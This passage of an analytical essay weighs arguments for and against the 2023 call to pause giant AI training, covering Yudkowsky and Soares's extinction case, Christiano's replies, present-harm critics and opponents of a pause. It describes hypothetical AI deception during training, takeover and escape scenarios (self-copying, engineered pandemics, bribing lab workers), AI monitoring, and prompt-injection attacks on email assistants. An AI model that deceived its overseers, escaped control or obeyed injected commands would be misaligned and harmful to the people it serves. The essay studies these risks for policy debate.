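Breeding is probably the better comparison, but breeders also select for behavior. Christiano agrees that a capable system with almost any motive would behave well in training to preserve its influence. Yudkowsky therefore has good grounds for claiming that good behavior does not prove good aims, but much weaker grounds for claiming that the aims would almost certainly be bad.

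The case also faces a philosophical objection to describing machines as having aims. Yudkowsky wrote in the essay that the danger does not depend on whether AI is conscious. In the book, he and Soares describe a chess engine as "wanting" to win because it defends its pieces, lays traps and ends up winning, and they treat any further question as one about the word's definition. The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* replies that whether a machine really wants anything affects what people should predict it will do, and that much of the argument therefore makes sense only if the machine is conscious. But people who play against a chess engine can predict quite well that it will protect its queen without having any view on its inner life.

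### Indifference and conflict

Yudkowsky expected the machine to kill people without malice, because "you are made of atoms it can use for something else". This draws on the older idea of instrumental convergence, that almost any final goal gives a system reason to seek resources and its own survival. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro described the idea in 2008, and Bostrom developed it further. watson's *Wenn jemand sie baut, sterben alle*, a Swiss article on the book, compares this to drivers having to stop for gas wherever they are going. People use land and energy that the system could use, and they might switch it off or build a rival. In the scenario Yudkowsky and Soares describe in the book, the victorious AI covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels.

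In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares answer each of the suggestions that a superhuman AI might keep people as workers, trading partners or pets, or might not care enough to kill them. They generally reply that keeping people happy and healthy would not be the most efficient way for an AI to achieve a strange goal, so it would not do this, just as humans do not make sure that their houses contain a prime number of stones.

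That comparison assumes no concern for people survives training. A system that learned from human writing might keep a little, which might be enough for something so powerful to leave humanity alone. Christiano accepts that AI could take over but finds Yudkowsky's reasoning about these shared incentives too loose to support his confidence. On this premise, the argument that humanity would lose control is considerably stronger than the argument that every human would die.

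In TIME, Yudkowsky compared humanity fighting a superintelligent AI to a ten-year-old playing chess against the engine Stockfish 15, and to the 11th century fighting the 21st. He argued that the AI would not need a body, because some laboratories make proteins from DNA sequences that customers email to them, and an AI could use this service to build artificial life. In a fuller version from 2022, the AI persuades or bribes someone to mix the proteins, which assemble into a microscopic factory. The factory's products then spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at the same moment. He called this scenario a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, so showing that this technology is impossible would not refute his argument.

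Kraus (2025) objected in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the website Lawfare, that intelligence is not the same as power. Companies could protect their models better against theft, biology laboratories could tighten security, and cheap AI monitors could read everything a more powerful system writes. Even a superhuman scientist might need a long time to run experiments. Billions of other capable AI agents might exist by then, and some could help defend people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep those agents on humanity's side, and that the agents might cooperate with one another and leave people out.

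Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree less about how a conflict between people and AI would end than about when it would happen. Christiano sees very little chance that people would keep control if extremely powerful unaligned systems were already running. But he expects weaker systems to transform research or cause disasters in more boring ways first, so the world would look very different from that of 2023 by the time the strongest systems arrived.

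### No second attempt

Yudkowsky shared Benjamin Rosman's worry that engineers might get only one chance at advanced AI. He argued that if a superhuman AI fails, the people who would have learned from the failure will be dead. He thought that anyone who held AGI research to the standards for a bridge meant to carry a couple of thousand cars would shut the research down the next day.

He gave several reasons why testing weaker systems first would not be enough. A system that can't overthrow its makers never faces a real choice about whether to do so, so its behavior reveals little about what it would choose if it could. A smarter system might deceive its testers. Abilities might also increase suddenly, causing many safeguards to fail at about the same time. He noted that humans abandoned evolution's goal during a sudden burst of technological progress, long after they invented farming.

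Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people must get alignment right on the first attempt that matters. But he thinks Yudkowsky often conflates this with the claim that they can't learn anything useful beforehand, which Christiano rejects. He argues that researchers can deliberately produce deception in weaker models and study it. Developers can also keep training a system as its intelligence gradually rises, so their methods never have to work across one enormous leap.

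But Christiano also concedes a point that helps the case for government action. He thinks companies will probably be able to sell valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure won't force them to solve it in time. In his view, this makes the problem much harder institutionally, though not scientifically.

Collier thinks the whole argument depends on a fast takeoff, meaning a sharp jump from AI that is worse than people at most mental tasks to AI that is better at nearly all of them. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described how such a jump could happen. A machine that is better than people at designing machines would design a still better one, and so on. Yudkowsky told Collier that his arguments do not need a fast takeoff. She disagrees, because if AI improves in small steps, researchers can learn something about future systems by studying current ones.

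Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in online material accompanying the book, that an AI too weak to kill its testers operates under different conditions from one that could kill everyone. They compare relying on tests of the weaker system to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it worked on Earth. Kraus asks why the line between the two kinds of AI should be so sharp.

Yudkowsky is right that even gradual progress must at some point produce the first system able to defeat humanity, and that nobody can safely test how it behaves once it knows it can. But the smaller the steps, the more that system will resemble the one before it, which people will have been able to study. Without a sudden jump in capability, the premise supports a serious risk of disaster much better than it supports near-certain disaster.

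### Decades of work

Yudkowsky estimated by rule of thumb that making superhuman AI safe could take 30 years or more. The field had needed more than 60 years to reach the abilities of 2023, and he thought safety could easily take half as long. The time spent building AI is weak evidence of how long it will take to make it safe, so the figure deserves little weight. His uncertainty about how long the work would take is easier to defend. Even the essay *We're Not Ready*, which takes a more moderate position on pausing, says that decades might or might not be enough.

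The main hope for speeding up alignment research is that AI will do much of it. Yudkowsky wrote that hearing this was OpenAI's plan should be enough to make any sensible person panic, and that DeepMind had no plan at all. Christiano is more hopeful. He expects AI to become useful for alignment research well before it becomes catastrophically dangerous, and he notes that in almost every field of research, checking a solution is much easier than finding one.

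Yudkowsky and Soares disagree on both points. They argue that an AI able to solve alignment independently would already be too smart and dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right. An interpretability tool (one that lets researchers look inside a model) might reveal a bad motive but not how to remove it. Researchers can check a mathematical proof or a faster computer chip more easily than the claim that a system will stay friendly once it can defeat them. That makes alignment a harder case than most of Christiano's examples, though some parts of the work will still be easy to check.

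### From the premises to a ban

Yudkowsky wanted the ban to cover even slightly better chatbots, not only superhuman AI, because nobody can calculate in advance which training run will cross a critical threshold. He argued that the ban therefore needed a safety margin, which would stop many harmless systems along with the dangerous one. Companies have since trained dozens of models at GPT-4's scale or above without causing human extinction. This shows that the margin in 2023 was wide, but it doesn't show where the threshold is.

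Each added premise also makes the argument weaker. Someone who gives each of the six premises a 90 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all six together a chance of about 53 percent. At 70 percent each, that falls to about 12 percent. Yudkowsky is much more confident than this, partly because he thinks alignment could fail for many separate reasons, any one of which would be enough. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI. Alexander puts MIRI's estimate at around 95 to 99 percent and his own at under 25 percent.

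The case for some kind of halt does not need Yudkowsky's certainty, because even a 12 percent chance of extinction would justify very expensive precautions. But drastic measures can do great harm when the fear behind them turns out to be wrong. Alexander gives the example of overpopulation, fear of which led governments to forcibly sterilize millions of people to prevent a disaster that never came. His counterexample is the early weeks of COVID-19, when the media dismissed the threat of a pandemic as speculative. Yudkowsky's high estimate matters most for the most dangerous part of his proposal, his willingness to risk war.

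### The policy package

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky had written that people could not simply decide not to build AGI. Chips were everywhere and algorithms kept improving, so if the most powerful actors held back, weaker ones would get there later. Restraint would only buy time unless progress in both hardware and software came to a complete stop across the whole Earth. Nine months later, his plan to close large GPU clusters, stop large training runs and track every GPU came close to meeting this condition. He spelled out several of its terms:

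- Every government and military would have to stop as well. If the United States went first, China would need to see that it was trying to prevent a catastrophe and not to gain an advantage.
- The cap on training compute would fall to make up for more efficient algorithms. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to about 10²² within ten years to have the same effect.
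- Immediate multinational agreements, backed by the threat of airstrikes, would keep the work from moving abroad.
- The possible exception for biology would not cover AI that reached the level of talking or planning.

Yudkowsky did not define a "large" cluster or training run, or say where the cap should start. He also left research on algorithms legal and relied on lowering the cap to offset any progress. By his own earlier reasoning, this is a weak point, because each new discovery would make smaller clusters dangerous and increase the number of chips that inspectors have to watch.

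He did not expect anyone to adopt the package, and in his note of 31 March he wrote that he expected everyone to die. But he argued that a coalition of nuclear powers could carry out the plan even if a country such as Russia refused to join. He thought a plan that needed every country's voluntary consent was impossible.

### The 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and it became a New York Times bestseller. Their claim is narrower than the title and covers only superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding, so in principle better science could make it safe.

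The book argues that training a system to succeed at difficult tasks also trains it to behave as if it wants things, because persistence and planning help it succeed. To show how far those wants could differ from what the system's makers intended, the book describes a fictional chatbot called Mink, which is trained to keep users engaged. In the simplest version, a superintelligent Mink keeps people in cages and makes them chat with it all day. In more complicated versions, it kills everyone and talks to artificial partners that suit it better, or to partners that send it strings of nonsense. The stories are meant to show that someone who knew only what Mink's makers had rewarded could not have predicted any of these results.

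They also compare alignment to three kinds of engineering in which mistakes are hard to correct. Engineers may discover a fault in a space probe only after launch, a nuclear reaction can get out of control before operators can respond, and computer security has to withstand an intelligent attacker. Kraus thinks such comparisons are informative but can't show how hard a technology with no close precedent will be.

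Three chapters tell the story of Sable, an AI that secretly copies itself, starts a pandemic and later becomes a superintelligence. At the start, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Kraus objects that the rest of the world in the story barely reacts. Sable's makers do no real safety testing, intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers, and nobody suspects an AI of causing the plague. Yudkowsky and Soares expect little from public alarm, because they think humanity responds badly to shocks.

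Their policy is stricter than the one in the TIME essay. They want to make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring, while frontier training runs use tens of thousands. They also call for a treaty, which MIRI has since drafted, to end all research and development that could lead to superintelligence. This would cover research on algorithms, which the essay's policy did not, but it would restrict far more people.

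Collier argues that such a low limit depends on Yudkowsky and Soares's particular view of the danger. They expect a single AI that other systems can't monitor or oppose, and that can improve its own code until the amount of hardware hardly matters. Someone who expects several AI systems to improve over years would have less reason to police so few chips. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares give fast takeoff only two sentences in their introduction and do not defend it.

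Her broader complaint is that their conclusion has not changed since the 2000s, although the technology has. In 2006 Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would write an AI by hand, and argued that its values would warp as it rapidly improved itself. In the book, he and Soares argue that its values will be alien because developers grow AI through training instead of writing it by hand. This does not refute them, because a general argument can still hold when the technology changes. But if they would have reached the same conclusion about hand-written software, the opacity of modern AI adds less to their case than readers of the book might think.

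Several sympathetic reviewers agreed that the danger was real but not that disaster was certain. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, wrote in *Book Review* that he agreed with the thesis if he could put "probably" before "dies". Soares used similar wording in his September 2026 essay *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, where he called the death of everyone on Earth "the most likely outcome" of building smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques.

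## The case that the letter aimed at the wrong dangers

Yudkowsky thought the pause letter understated the danger from AI, while other critics thought it named the wrong dangers. These critics also wanted regulation, but they worried about people AI was already hurting and thought talk of extinction made those people easier to ignore.

The critics' argument assumes that legislators, journalists and funders can take on only a few AI problems at a time. A company loses little by warning that a future system might end humanity, because it does not sell that system yet, but a rule requiring it to pay artists for training on their work would cost it money now. Companies therefore have a reason to prefer the debate about extinction, and that debate can draw attention away from current harms even if everyone who fears extinction is sincere.

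In the Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, sociologist Alex Hanna and linguist Emily Bender listed neglected harms, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. Employers also use management software to underpay workers, and some lay people off and rehire them for less to correct machine output. Hanna and Bender thought extinction talk had already affected policy. When AI executives met President Biden in the summer of 2023, they made voluntary commitments that the two called "toothless" and that hinted at theoretical catastrophes instead of dealing with real harms.

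### The Stochastic Parrots authors' statement

The Future of Life Institute had cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* in support of its opening claim about risk. On 31 March 2023 the paper's authors, Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected in a statement published by DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded. They named three harms that they thought the letter ignored:

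- Companies exploit workers and commit "massive data theft" to build products that enrich a few firms.
- Synthetic text and images spread prejudice and make it harder to find reliable information.
- Power is collecting in a few hands, which worsens inequality.

They blamed the omission on longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a top moral priority because far more people may live then than now. A longtermist may think a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction matters more than a large benefit to people today. The four authors called longtermism a "dangerous ideology" and associated the institute with a vision of enhanced posthumans who colonize space and create trillions of digital people.

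The case for a pause does not depend on longtermism. Yudkowsky expected AI to kill people who are alive now, and Carlsmith's estimate covered the period up to 2070. Someone who gives no weight to distant generations would consider extinction a smaller loss, but would have no reason to think it less likely.

Their point about responsibility is stronger. They thought language like the letter's "powerful digital minds" led people to trust chatbots too much and to blame the software itself. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders", they wrote. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs, tell people when they are looking at synthetic media, and answer for their products' output.

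They agreed with the institute that AI-made content should be watermarked and that decisions should not be left to unelected tech leaders. But they did not want academics to make those decisions either, since many depend on Silicon Valley for money. They wanted the people most affected to have a say, such as immigrants under automated border surveillance, artists, gig workers, and the workers traumatized by filtering chatbots' output. Mitchell told Reuters, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

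The institute's April policy paper came closer to their position on liability and disclosure, but did nothing to answer their complaint about workers.

### Three pairs of harms

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, replied to the letter on 29 March in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. In *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, they agreed with the Future of Life Institute that misinformation, safety and effects on work were three of the main risks of AI. But they thought the institute had in each case picked a speculative version of the problem over one that was already hurting people.

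The institute feared a flood of machine-made propaganda. Kapoor and Narayanan answered that distributing lies had always been harder than writing them, and that a language model does not supply an audience. Openly available models had been able to write disinformation for some time, but the two knew of no prominent campaign that had used them. They worried more about ordinary users trusting a model that produces plausible statements instead of true ones. The technology site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 articles of financial advice and later found errors in 41 of them.

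The institute asked whether to automate away all jobs. Kapoor and Narayanan instead expected AI to shift power from workers to companies. Makers of image generators had used artists' work without credit or payment, and workers who filtered toxic material for ChatGPT earned less than $2 an hour. A pause on new models would not help either group. Kapoor and Narayanan suggested taxing AI companies to fund the arts, though they saw little political will for it.

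The third pair contrasted loss of control of civilization with security flaws in products already on the market. Users had already tricked almost every released chatbot into leaking confidential details. Kapoor and Narayanan expected worse once companies connected chatbots to email and other software, because an attacker could then take over someone's assistant to steal data or shut down systems. They agreed that people should think about the long term, but complained that "sci-fi worries" had drawn resources away from problems like these.

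### Criti-hype

Kapoor and Narayanan also accused the institute of criti-hype, which is criticism that exaggerates the power of what it criticizes. The blog post *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* credits the word to Lee Vinsel and applies it to Meta's advertising. A critic who warns that Meta can control minds repeats the company's sales pitch, since investors would pay a great deal for a machine that can make anyone buy anything.

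The institute cited OpenAI's own report on GPT-4 as evidence that AI was becoming competitive with humans. Kapoor and Narayanan thought that tests designed for people were poor evidence of how useful a model would be at work. They argued that exaggerating the model's abilities would make OpenAI's product look more impressive and give the company a safety excuse for withholding details from outside researchers.

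The Future of Life Institute replied that it was assuming human-level AI was possible and might arrive sooner than many expected. It admitted that it might be wrong.

A warning is criti-hype only if it overstates what the technology can do. Kapoor and Narayanan had a fair case about GPT-4, but the institute was mainly worried about later systems, and those have come closer to what it feared. Hanna and Bender described language models as unable to reason, comparing them to enormous Magic 8 Balls. In July 2026, Narayanan said in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* that AI was already writing most code and might transform the world as much as electricity had.

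### Nuclear weapons and cheap software

The institute argued in the letter that society had paused other potentially catastrophic technologies and could do the same with AI. Kapoor and Narayanan thought this containment approach suited nuclear weapons and human cloning but not language models, which cost far less to build and which many people already knew how to make. Programmers had also compressed models to run on ordinary hardware. A 4-gigabyte version of Meta's LLaMA, roughly as capable as GPT-3, worked on a 2020 MacBook Air, and nobody can withdraw a file that size once people have copied it. Kapoor and Narayanan preferred to regulate products, with different rules for a search engine, a personal assistant and a medical tool.

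*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) compares controlling AI with controlling nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get, and even with that advantage governments have had to rely on inspectors, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. The paper argues that AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck, so controls would have to become steadily more intrusive. It describes limits on chip exports as modest but says they would do little to stop dangerous abilities from spreading.

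This argument is much stronger for finished models than for training new ones. Anyone can copy LLaMA, but few companies could have trained a successor to GPT-4, and the institute wanted to stop only that training. Kapoor and Narayanan's best answer is that better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost of reaching a given level of ability, which is also why Yudkowsky wanted a cap on compute that falls over time.

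### Evidence on distraction

The institute denied that it was ignoring present harms. In its answers to common questions, it wrote that present harms and future risks were "not mutually exclusive challenges". It listed discrimination, misinformation, environmental damage and the concentration of economic power among the present harms, and said it had supported the EU's AI Act and other measures against them.

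*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), which the letter cites, argues that the harm existing AI does to society can make other existential risks worse. Its co-author Shiri Dori-Hacohen, who disliked the letter's use of her work, told Reuters that AI could affect decisions about climate change or nuclear war without reaching human-level intelligence.

The institute's answer does not settle the matter, because two dangers can both be real and still compete for attention. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested for this effect in individuals. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some people read five news items about AI as an existential threat, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.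 Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were or how much they would matter.

Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms, which they thought more likely than catastrophe regardless of what they had read. In the second experiment, the extinction stories did seem to distract people from immediate harms, lowering the rated impact of those harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result fell just short of statistical significance after adjustment for the number of tests, and the third and largest experiment did not reproduce it.

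The experiments are good evidence that frightening headlines don't make ordinary readers forget present problems. But the critics were mostly worried about institutions, and a survey taken minutes after someone reads five headlines can't show how a parliament or a foundation will divide its time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, draws the same distinction and treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

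Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked more directly at institutions and found the distraction argument largely unsupported. They thought ChatGPT explained the boom in AI investment more simply than talk of extinction did. They also pointed out that tobacco and energy companies had usually played down the dangers of their products, not exaggerated them. Politicians had also kept working on present harms. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models but signed several on deepfakes and other current problems. Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

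Risto Uuk, the paper's second author, works for the Future of Life Institute, so the paper is not neutral. Its evidence shows that attention to present harms held steady or grew while extinction was in the news, but not how much it would have grown otherwise. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some distraction is possible, for instance where one group wants to spend effort cleaning biased training data and the other thinks this would not reduce the risk of extinction.

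Experts do not seem to have settled on either set of dangers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to pick the three areas of AI risk that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8 percent chose them. Concentration of power, disinformation, the loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous AI capabilities followed, each chosen by 21 to 24 percent.

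### The 2023 predictions in hindsight

Kapoor and Narayanan's reply contained several predictions that later events can test.

**Disinformation.** They doubted that language models would cause a wave of effective propaganda. In December 2024 they examined 78 election deepfakes and concluded that political misinformation was "not an AI Problem", according to *At a glance*, their guide to their own essays. This supports the prediction, but they were checking their own work, and models have improved a lot since. The 2026 expert study is less favorable to their ranking of the harms. Disinformation was among the top concerns experts named most often, while overreliance and unsafe use, the problem they considered more real, ranked 20th of 24 for severity.

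**Model size.** They wrote that larger models were no longer the main source of new abilities, which would instead come from connecting models to other software. The rise of coding agents shows they were right that those connections mattered, but companies also went on to training runs far larger than GPT-4's. The best agents use both, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to progress. If extra compute had stopped mattering in 2023, a cap on training runs would have achieved little, so the fact that they were partly wrong helps the case for a pause.

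The prediction that AI assistants would be hacked came true. A language model processes its user's instructions and any documents as one stream of text, so an attacker can hide commands in a document. In 2024, researchers built a worm that spread between AI email assistants in a test environment. In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed a flaw, since fixed, that let an attacker extract a company's data from Microsoft's Copilot by sending an email that nobody had to open or click on.

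Kapoor and Narayanan had stressed that such attacks did not require a big advance in AI's abilities. By May 2026, though, they were also warning that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders and put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. More capable models make that danger worse, so limits on training could have affected it.

**Open models.** They said that containing models that run on consumer hardware was a "non-starter". Three years later, they estimated that models anyone can download were at most a few months behind the best closed ones. They were right that such models would spread, but this does not show that a pause at the frontier would have failed. Developers of open models also need large training runs to keep up, and a pause covering all laboratories would have stopped those too.

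### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expanded their objections into a broader position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world while people stayed in charge of them. They contrast this with the idea of AI as a new species that might escape control. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they said they were shifting their focus from present harms toward the medium term, and they renamed their newsletter after the essay.

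They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, however fast laboratories improve it, because someone has to turn each new method into a product, and then people and organizations have to change how they work. Factories took nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station to get much benefit from electricity, because owners had to redesign whole buildings around production lines. Narayanan sees the same pattern in software. AI now writes most of the code, but the number of employed software engineers is still growing, because people still decide what to build and take responsibility for the result.

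The essay calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative risk", meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero but more research could find out. Its example is the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032 until further measurements resolved the question. By contrast, no observation today can reveal whether there will be a nuclear war in the next decade. The essay argues that governments should respond to a speculative risk by funding research, and should be reluctant to restrict people's freedom because of it.

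They also doubt that a dangerously misaligned system would ever get much power. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before they trusted it with anything important. This is a good answer to fears of a machine that takes orders too literally, but Yudkowsky was more worried about one that behaves well until it no longer has to. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception a "mere engineering problem", which developers can tackle by examining a model's internals and using other AI systems to detect it. They are confident that these methods will keep working as models improve, and this is probably their deepest disagreement with him.

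*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, disputes six of the essay's claims. One is that governments can treat speculative risks as a separate, low-priority category. The asteroid example arguably supports the group's position, since a 2 percent chance of impact would have been enough reason to start planning a deflection if the measurements had taken years.

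*AI as Normal Technology* rejects nonproliferation, meaning limits on who can obtain powerful AI. It instead recommends building resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover, through better cybersecurity, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, protection for whistleblowers and wide access to AI for defenders. The paper concedes that wide access could make a superintelligence harder to control, but restricting powerful AI to a few companies would increase the inequality and concentration of power that it considers the greatest dangers. The two sets of concerns can therefore require opposite policies, which challenges the Future of Life Institute's claim that they are "not mutually exclusive" more seriously than competition for attention does.

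Narayanan and Kapoor have since named two limits to their argument. In their May 2026 essay, a response to the journalist Derek Thompson, they noted that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, because attackers need not wait for organizations to change their habits. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He takes that possibility seriously but is not "losing sleep over it", partly because he thinks no laboratory achievement could suddenly put everyone out of work.

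## The case that a pause would do more harm than good

Kapoor and Narayanan thought a pause would do nothing about the real harms of AI. Other opponents thought it would add new ones: lost benefits, an advantage for China, a dangerous jump in AI capabilities once training resumed, and worse safety research in the meantime. Some of them considered an AI catastrophe a fantasy, but others feared one and opposed a pause for that reason.

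### Lost lives and knowledge

On 7 April 2023 LeCun and Andrew Ng, the founder of the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, held a public conversation called *Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea* (2023). LeCun thought that delaying research smacked of "a new wave of obscurantism", according to *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*. He compared AI to the printing press, which the Catholic Church resisted. He said that the press led to a couple of centuries of religious war but also to the Enlightenment and modern democracy, and that the Ottoman Empire stopped the press and became an intellectual backwater. Ng argued that a model better than GPT-4 would improve the AI products people were already using in education, health care and coaching, so holding it back would hurt the people it could have helped.

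The Ottoman delay was far longer than the pause of at least six months that the Future of Life Institute requested. Muslim printers in the empire did not set up a press until the 1720s, well over two centuries after Gutenberg. LeCun's position was also more compatible with the institute's request than his first remark suggests. He wanted governments to regulate products but not research, and he considered OpenAI's work on GPT-4, the kind of work the institute most wanted to stop, to be product development.

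The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *If AI scaling is to be shut down* (2023), also brought up the printing press. He was spending the year at OpenAI, working on the theory of AI safety, and he put four questions to the letter's signatories:

- Would their reasoning have justified pausing almost any new technology, such as the press, radio or the internet?
- Why six months, and not six weeks or six years?
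- How would anyone know that it was safe to resume?
- How could people who had mocked GPT as a stochastic parrot now call it an existential danger?

Aaronson did not find the idea of a pause absurd. He wrote that one major human tragedy caused by a generative model might persuade him to support one. He also thought that people who shared Yudkowsky's views could answer all four questions. They could reply that AI might become to humans what humans are to orangutans, and that six months is too short but better than nothing. They could also say that they would resume only when people understood AI well enough to explain mathematically why it would do no harm, and that they feared GPT-4 because it was impressive. The TIME essay gives no test for resuming, so Aaronson supplied this one. He was confused instead by the signatories who ridiculed both GPT's abilities and the predictions of doom.

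Those signatories do have an answer to the fourth question. An unreliable product can do a lot of damage if millions of people trust it. But that is a much weaker reason to stop a training run than to hold back a release.

LeCun, like Aaronson, was waiting for evidence of harm. He thought a company should stop deploying a product once a small trial revealed real harm, just as people had gradually made cars safer with better brakes, seat belts and traffic signals. Ng added that a government can order a company to switch off its servers, whereas nobody can recall an escaped virus. This approach works for harms that start small but fails if the first clear evidence is a system that people can no longer switch off. Both men dismissed that possibility because they thought human-level AI was decades away. Progress since 2023 has made Ng's estimate of 30 or 50 years hard to defend.

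The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, worked out the cost in lives while taking the danger seriously. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, because about 170,000 people die every day without it. In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, with probability x, everyone dies at once. Launching it immediately then gives people more expected years than never launching it if

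(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the size of the prize. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

Bostrom's formula compares launching now with never launching, so it is a much stronger argument against a permanent halt than against a short pause. On the same assumptions, the average person has roughly a 1.2 percent chance of dying during a six-month wait. If an immediate launch carried a 20 percent risk of killing everyone, the wait would be worthwhile if it cut that risk by at least about one percentage point.

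The model also counts only people alive today. In 2003 Bostrom argued that if future generations count as well, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely. He has not abandoned that concern, and in the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* he wrote that he would not argue that the perspective of existing people is the correct one.

### Rivals

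Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told an Australian newspaper on 6 April 2023 that a six-month pause "will simply benefit China", as Fortune (2023) reported. He wanted everyone to meet as soon as possible and agree on guardrails instead. The computer scientist Henry Kautz predicted in a comment on Aaronson's blog that a government moratorium would last longer than six months, and that the United States and Europe would severely underfund AI research for years while China advanced rapidly.

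A pause could also help commercial rivals. Spinellis, in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* (2023), pointed out that a limit set at GPT-4's level would mainly stop OpenAI, while other companies, including some that employed signatories, could keep improving their models until they matched GPT-4. He thought a sincere letter would have set a much lower limit and asked for a longer pause, because six months is too short for democracies to pass the laws it called for.

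The institute replied that six months was "not long enough" for others to catch up. That depends on the size of the lead, and the institute gave no figure for it. If American laboratories stopped for six months while Chinese laboratories continued at full speed, a one-year American lead would shrink to six months, and a three-month lead would become a three-month deficit.

By 2026 the leads were short. Bostrom wrote that it was unclear which developer was ahead, and that any lead was only a few months. Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that freely downloadable models were at most a few months behind the best closed ones. Chinese laboratories make the strongest downloadable models, which suggests that China is about equally close. The institute's 2023 assurance would be hard to defend for an American pause today.

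The simple subtraction may exaggerate the loss, though, because the follower may move more slowly without a leader to learn from. In October 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* that China had so far only copied American advances, and that nobody knew whether it could do cutting-edge work. A country that relies on copying will slow down as it approaches a leader that has paused.

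Alexander was summarizing a debate held the month before on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. All the participants thought AI was dangerous, yet the organizers could not find anyone to defend the institute's simple six-month pause. The most thorough opponent was the AI researcher Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*. She expected any realistic pause to cover only some countries. The least careful researchers would join laboratories elsewhere, possibly working remotely, and illegal laboratories would rent computing power abroad. Governments outside the pause would invest heavily to get ahead. As they caught up, they would in effect set a deadline for the countries that had paused.

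A pause that every leading country joined would avoid most of this, but many opponents doubt that one is possible. The Internet Governance Project (2026), an internet policy research group, argues that each government would have a strong incentive to cheat, and that nobody could enforce the agreement against a state as large as China or the United States. In the 2023 debate, David Manheim, who favored a pause with regulation, argued that treaties often do some good without perfect compliance, citing arms limitation and the ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Alexander added that countries could start negotiating and sign only if enough others did, and that China's possible refusal is therefore a poor reason not to ask.

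The small gap might even make a joint pause easier. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced when dangerous systems became possible, neither could risk stopping alone, but both might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centers were idle. The argument about rivals is therefore strong against a long pause by one country but much weaker against a joint pause.

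### Compute overhang

Belrose mainly feared what would happen when a pause ended. If chips keep improving and accumulating while nobody may train a larger model, the first laboratory to resume can jump several model sizes at once. This unused computing capacity is called a compute overhang. Belrose thinks almost all the risk of an AI catastrophe comes from sudden jumps, because they leave people little time to notice a problem and fix it. On this view, an overhang would make a pause dangerous even if every country observed it.

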